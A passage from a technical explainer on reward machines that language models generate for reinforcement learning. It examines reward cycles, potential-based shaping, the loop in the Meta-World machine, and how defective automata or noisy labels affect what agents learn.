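- An automaton that rejects a valid way of doing the task, such as one with a forced order or an unreachable accepting state, is incompatible. The first reward on a trace that it rejects proves it wrong.

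In the second case, the program adds the trace to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, the agent learns without advice. If the agent is following a red-first automaton, the program requests a new one only after the agent completes the task blue-first by chance. In the key-and-chest room, the agent would probably do so early, because the blue key is so near the start.

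Alsadat and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the best policy with probability 1 even if the language model's answers are as bad as possible. The proof requires long episodes, at least

$$m = \max\{\,2\,|M|\,(|A|+1)\,n_{\max},\ |M|\,(|A|+1)^2\,\}$$

steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states, $|A|$ the number of states in the true reward machine, and $n_{\max}$ the size of the largest generated automaton. With 100 squares and four combinations of keys, the key-and-chest room has 400 environment states. If both machines have six states, the bound is 2 × 400 × 7 × 6 = 33,600 steps, for a task that takes 18. It is a worst-case figure, and agents can learn from much shorter episodes, but it means that the guarantee gives little idea of the actual training time.

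The experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and a simulated car that has to pass through intersections on the way to its destination. In one of the two tasks, the compatible automaton had only two states, while the true reward machine had five. The automaton amounted to the rule that no reward can come before the car has passed the first intersection legally. Used as advice, it shortened training, but if it had been the only reward, the car would have learned to reach the first intersection and stop.

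In the other task, several routes led to the destination, but the language model's automaton required the car to go through the first intersection. After a counterexample, the model produced an automaton without that requirement. Agents that started with the wrong automaton still learned faster than agents with none. Without the request for a new automaton, a wrong one could make training slower than no advice.

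A defect in this method slows learning, partly because the program restarts the value estimates each time it stores a new trace or changes the automaton. Alsadat and colleagues report convergence about 30% faster overall. That figure comes from two versions of one driving task with five runs each, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. It also depends on how often the language model's automaton is compatible to begin with.

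### Reward cycles

A reward cycle is the one defect in the table that defeats an added environment reward. Suppose that the agent can drop a key and pick it up again, at one step each. The machine gives 0.2 for each pickup and returns to the earlier state, without a penalty, when the agent drops the key. From the first pickup onwards, the loop is worth

$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.99^2} = 10.05.$$

The agent reaches the blue key at step 4, so the loop is worth 9.65 from the start. Finishing the task is worth 1.20, made up of 0.19 for the first key, 0.18 for the second and 0.83 for the chest. The environment's own reward raises this total to 2.04. Without the environment's reward, the machine's reward for opening the chest would have to exceed about 11 for finishing to be worth more than the loop.

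All the transitions in this machine lead to the right states, and only the rewards are wrong. It accepts exactly the traces it should, so the comparison of accepting sequences that Parac and Ardon use would not detect the error.

A program can find such loops without running the environment by treating the machine as a graph, with each transition's reward as its length, and looking for a closed path with a positive total. Standard shortest-path algorithms do this once the signs of the rewards are reversed. The search may also report loops that the environment never allows, such as one that needs a second red key.

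The obvious repair is to subtract 0.2 when the agent drops the key. The rewards around the loop then sum to zero, but discounting leaves a small remainder because the penalty comes one step after the reward. Each round is worth 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002, and looping forever is worth 0.10. Picking up the key and keeping it is worth 0.2, so the agent has no reason to loop.

### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

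Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave an exact solution in 1999, known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state $u$ a number $\Phi(u)$, its potential, and adds the following reward to every step from $u$ to $u'$:

$$F(u, u') = \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0),$$

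because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, on the following step, with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, or if the episode never ends, the first term vanishes. What remains is $-\Phi(u_0)$, which is the same for every policy. The shaping therefore shifts all returns by one constant, and the best policy stays the best.

For the key-and-chest machine, let the potential be 0 without a key, 0.2 with one key, 0.4 with both, and 0 in "done" and "failed".

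| Step | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 | +0.198 |
| Walk with one key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 | −0.002 |
| Drop the only key | 0.99 × 0 − 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Take the second key | 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2 | +0.196 |
| Walk with both keys | 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.4 | −0.004 |
| Open the chest with both keys | 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.4 | +0.6 |

Taking the key and dropping it a step later now gives 0.198 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0, so the loop adds nothing to the return. On the route blue, red, chest, the extra rewards and penalties add up to zero and the return is 0.835, as before. But the agent gets its first positive reward at step 4 instead of step 18.

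A language model asked for sensible reward sizes is unlikely to write numbers like these. The small penalty for walking with a key looks odd, and the ARM-FM format makes it awkward to include, because every state's waiting line would need its own reward. Letting a program compute the shaping from the finished machine is easier. Parac and Ardon work backwards from the accepting state, multiplying by 0.9 for each transition. For the key-and-chest machine, that gives potentials of 0.9 with both keys, 0.81 with one and 0.729 with none. In their gridworld, agents converged faster with this shaping than with the machine's reward alone. The language model then only has to get the states, the guards and the final reward right.

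Shaping preserves the best policy for the underlying reward. If that reward comes from the machine and the key stages are missing, the shaped agent still walks straight to the chest, and probably learns to do so sooner. If it comes from the environment and the machine supplies only potentials, no defect in the machine can change the best policy. An agent with a red-first chain would then go back to the 18-step route, because the machine no longer gives a bonus for following its own order. ARM-FM's generated machines could be used this way with a small change to the training code, and a bad machine would at worst slow learning.

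### The guarantee in ARM-FM

Creus Castanver and colleagues use a proposition rather than potentials. They assume that the rewards around any loop of the machine add up to zero or less, and that the final reward is larger than the total the agent can collect without finishing. They argue that if both assumptions hold, a policy that is best under the machine's reward is also best for the original task.

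The proof sketch leaves out a third assumption, that the machine accepts exactly when the agent has done the task. A key-and-chest machine without its key stages has no loops and a single reward of 1, so it satisfies both written conditions, but its best policy goes straight to the chest. The proposition is about reward sizes in a correct machine and does not cover the defects that language models introduce.

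Discounting weakens the proposition even for a correct machine. For example, the six-state key-and-chest table could also give a reward of 0.11 for picking up the red key first. There is no loop, and the final reward of 1 is much larger. But the 30-step route is now worth 0.099 + 0.740 = 0.839, slightly more than the 0.835 of the 18-step route, so the agent switches to the longer route. Without discounting, both routes would be equally good for the original task and the proposition would hold. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 for all its training runs.

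The paper says that all its machines avoid positive loops. The printed ones look like this, if each Craftium reward belongs to its own transition:

| Machine as printed | Best sum around a loop | Most reward before the last transition | Reward on the last transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 |
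| KeyCorridor | no loop | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Craftium | no loop | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta-World | **+0.20** | 1.4 without loops | 1.5 |

Only DoorKey and BlockedUnlockPickup meet both conditions. The shortfalls in the last column probably don't matter much, because the agent keeps its earlier rewards when it finishes. Counting the environment's own reward as part of the final one might also eliminate them. A large final reward matters when finishing ends a continuing stream of rewards, and such a stream requires a loop. The condition about loops therefore matters more, and the Meta-World machine violates it.

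### The loop in the Meta-World machine

In the printed Meta-World machine, a robot arm gets a reward of 0.20 for getting near the object and 0.40 for grasping it. If it loses its grip, it gets −0.40 and the machine returns to the start state, so each round adds up to +0.20. The arm doesn't have to move away between rounds, because it is still near the object after releasing it and gets the 0.20 reward again.

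The penalty for letting go cancels only the reward for the grasp, but the machine goes back two stages, so the agent can earn the reward for being near the object a second time. One fix is to assign each state a running total (0 at the start, 0.20 near the object, 0.60 when holding it, 1.40 near the goal) and set each transition's reward to the new state's total minus the old state's. The printed machine already does this except between the start state and the grasp, where the two rewards should be +0.60 and −0.60 instead of +0.40 and −0.40.

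Suppose one round of the loop takes 8 steps. In an episode of 500 steps without discounting, an agent that repeats the loop earns about 62 × 0.20 = 12.4, while one that finishes the task earns 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.80 + 1.50 = 2.9. Discounting narrows the gap considerably. Consider an arm that has just grasped the object, with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose it lets go on the next step, collects the reward for being near on the step after that, and grasps again on the eighth. Repeating this forever is worth 2.19. Carrying the object to the goal is worth more only if the goal region is at most 4 steps away. An extra reward of 1 from the environment for success raises that limit to 40 steps.

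The comparison also depends on whether success ends the episode, which the paper does not specify. If the episode continued and the environment gave its reward at every step while the object was in place, finishing could earn far more than the loop.

The rewards that GPT-4o first wrote for these tasks trapped the agent in a local optimum, where it grasped the object without moving it and small changes in behaviour didn't help, although a better behaviour existed. A person later rescaled the rewards. Creus Castanver and colleagues say that their appendix shows the machines used in the experiments, so the printed values are probably the rescaled ones. In that case, the person who rescaled them either left the loop in place or introduced it. If the appendix instead shows the first version, the loop could partly explain the local optimum, because it rewards repeated grasping without transport.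 An agent could also get stuck there because it rarely reached the next reward by chance.

Whichever version ran, agents with the machine did better than agents with only the sparse reward on most of the five robot tasks. So the loop, if present, probably didn't take over on every task. Exploiting it requires the arm to release and regrasp an object reliably, and an agent that learned to carry the object first may never have practised that. Counting how often the machine passes through the grasp state in each episode would show whether an agent was exploiting the loop. A normal episode has one or two passes, and an agent in the loop would have dozens.

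### Reward flooding in code without an automaton

The same kind of failure is common when language models write reward functions directly as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports two recurring failures in Python reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt for MiniGrid tasks: misreadings of the environment's interface, and *reward flooding*, in which intermediate rewards for a task accumulate until they outweigh the reward for completing it.

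This study concerns Python reward functions, and automata have some protection against repeated rewards. A line of code that adds 0.2 whenever the agent holds a key does so on every step, which can total up to 20 at a discount factor of 0.99. An automaton that gives 0.2 on the transition from "no key" to "one key" gives it once. The Python functions could also have avoided the repeated reward, because they had a small memory that lasted through the episode, but the model had to write code that used it. An automaton's states provide this memory by default, and the protection fails only when the automaton has a loop or when merging states turns a rewarded transition into a self-loop.

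The results show that badly designed rewards can be worse than none, at least within a fixed training budget. These are success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Environment's reward only | Reward function written in one attempt | After up to three rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, crossing a room with lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
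| DoorKey, 5 × 5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |

On the larger 8 × 8 version of DoorKey, revised reward functions reached a 97.6% success rate, compared with 2.3% for the environment's reward alone. Extra rewards are therefore risky, but they help when the task is too hard to learn without them. A low success rate after 3,000 episodes could mean a changed goal or slower learning, and the table doesn't show which. Longer training would distinguish the two, because a slow learner would catch up, while an agent with a different goal would get better at pursuing that goal instead.

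On the 8 × 8 DoorKey task, Wang and colleagues attribute about 96% of the variation in outcomes to which reward function the model wrote, though the interval around that estimate runs from 66% to 100%. Training again with the same function and a different random seed barely changed the outcome. If the same holds for generated automata, it is better to generate a new automaton after a failed training run than to repeat the run.

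Two of Wang and colleagues' diagnostic rules apply directly to automata. The first flags a mean shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, a sign that the agent may be collecting rewards without doing the task. The second flags a success rate and a mean reward that are both below 0.1, a sign that the rewards give too little guidance. Applied only to the machine's reward in the key-and-chest room, the first rule would detect the missing key stages and the missing lava lines, and the second would detect the impossible guard. Neither would detect a forced order, since the agent succeeds every time. The rules need a separate measure of success, and Wang and colleagues found that they raise false alarms on locomotion tasks, which have no clear moment of success.

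The evidence that such feedback helps is mixed. Much of the gain came from including a fixed list of typical failures in the prompt, whether or not the diagnosis matched the run. When the one-attempt prompt included the same guidance, the advantage of revision varied across three language models and two tasks, and none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

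### What a wrong state costs

Parac and Ardon report error rates for generated machines, but they trained their agents only on expert-written ones, so they did not measure how much the errors harm the agent. Varricchione and colleagues' comparison of strict and loose machines shows the harm from forcing an order, and Alsadat and colleagues trained agents with a wrong automaton as advice. Neither study covers an agent whose only reward comes from a defective machine, such as one with a missing failure state.

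The closest substitute for a test of defective machines is Parac and Ardon's GeoGrid test, in which labels were randomly flipped but the machine stayed correct. The labels flipped at the same rate in training and testing. A flipped label can put the machine in the wrong state, and the agent then receives the wrong rewards and the wrong information about its progress.

| Task | Flip rate | Episodes with a wrong machine state | Success, labels taken as correct | Success, probability kept for each state |
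|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six objects in colour order | 0 | none | 98% | 99% |
| | 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| | 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| | 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |
| Red, blue, green, no triangles | 0 | none | 95% | 94% |
| | 0.5% | 11% | 82% | 90% |
| | 2% | 37% | 70% | 85% |
| | 5% | 64% | 42% | 79% |

When labels are taken as correct, the success rate stays close to the share of episodes in which the machine's state was never wrong. On the six-object task at the 2% flip rate, for instance, 54% of episodes had no wrong state, and 55% succeeded. This suggests that one wrong state usually makes the agent fail the episode, although the two figures are less close at the highest flip rate and on the other task.

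Label noise is random, so the rewards are still right more often than not and the agent keeps learning the real task. A missing transition in the automaton causes the same error in every episode, so the agent can learn to exploit it. The noise figures therefore probably understate the harm from defects that reward the wrong behaviour, though they overstate it for harmless defects, such as a merger of "red" and "blue" when pickups can't repeat.

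Keeping a probability for each state wouldn't help with a defective automaton either. The method estimates which of the machine's states the agent is in, so if the right state is missing, it can't receive any probability.

The learning algorithm also affects how much a fault matters. On the robot-arm task of closing and locking the drawer and window, the vision-language model's labels were poor. Agents trained with implicit Q-learning succeeded in 53% of episodes, against 97% with perfect labels. Agents trained with flow Q-learning reached 92% with the same faulty labels, though they did worse than the first group on the two cube tasks. Both algorithms learned only from a fixed set of recorded episodes, so their agents could exploit a faulty reward only through behaviour in the recordings. Agents that explore for themselves, like those in ARM-FM and LARL-RM, can find the loop or the shortcut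 on their own.
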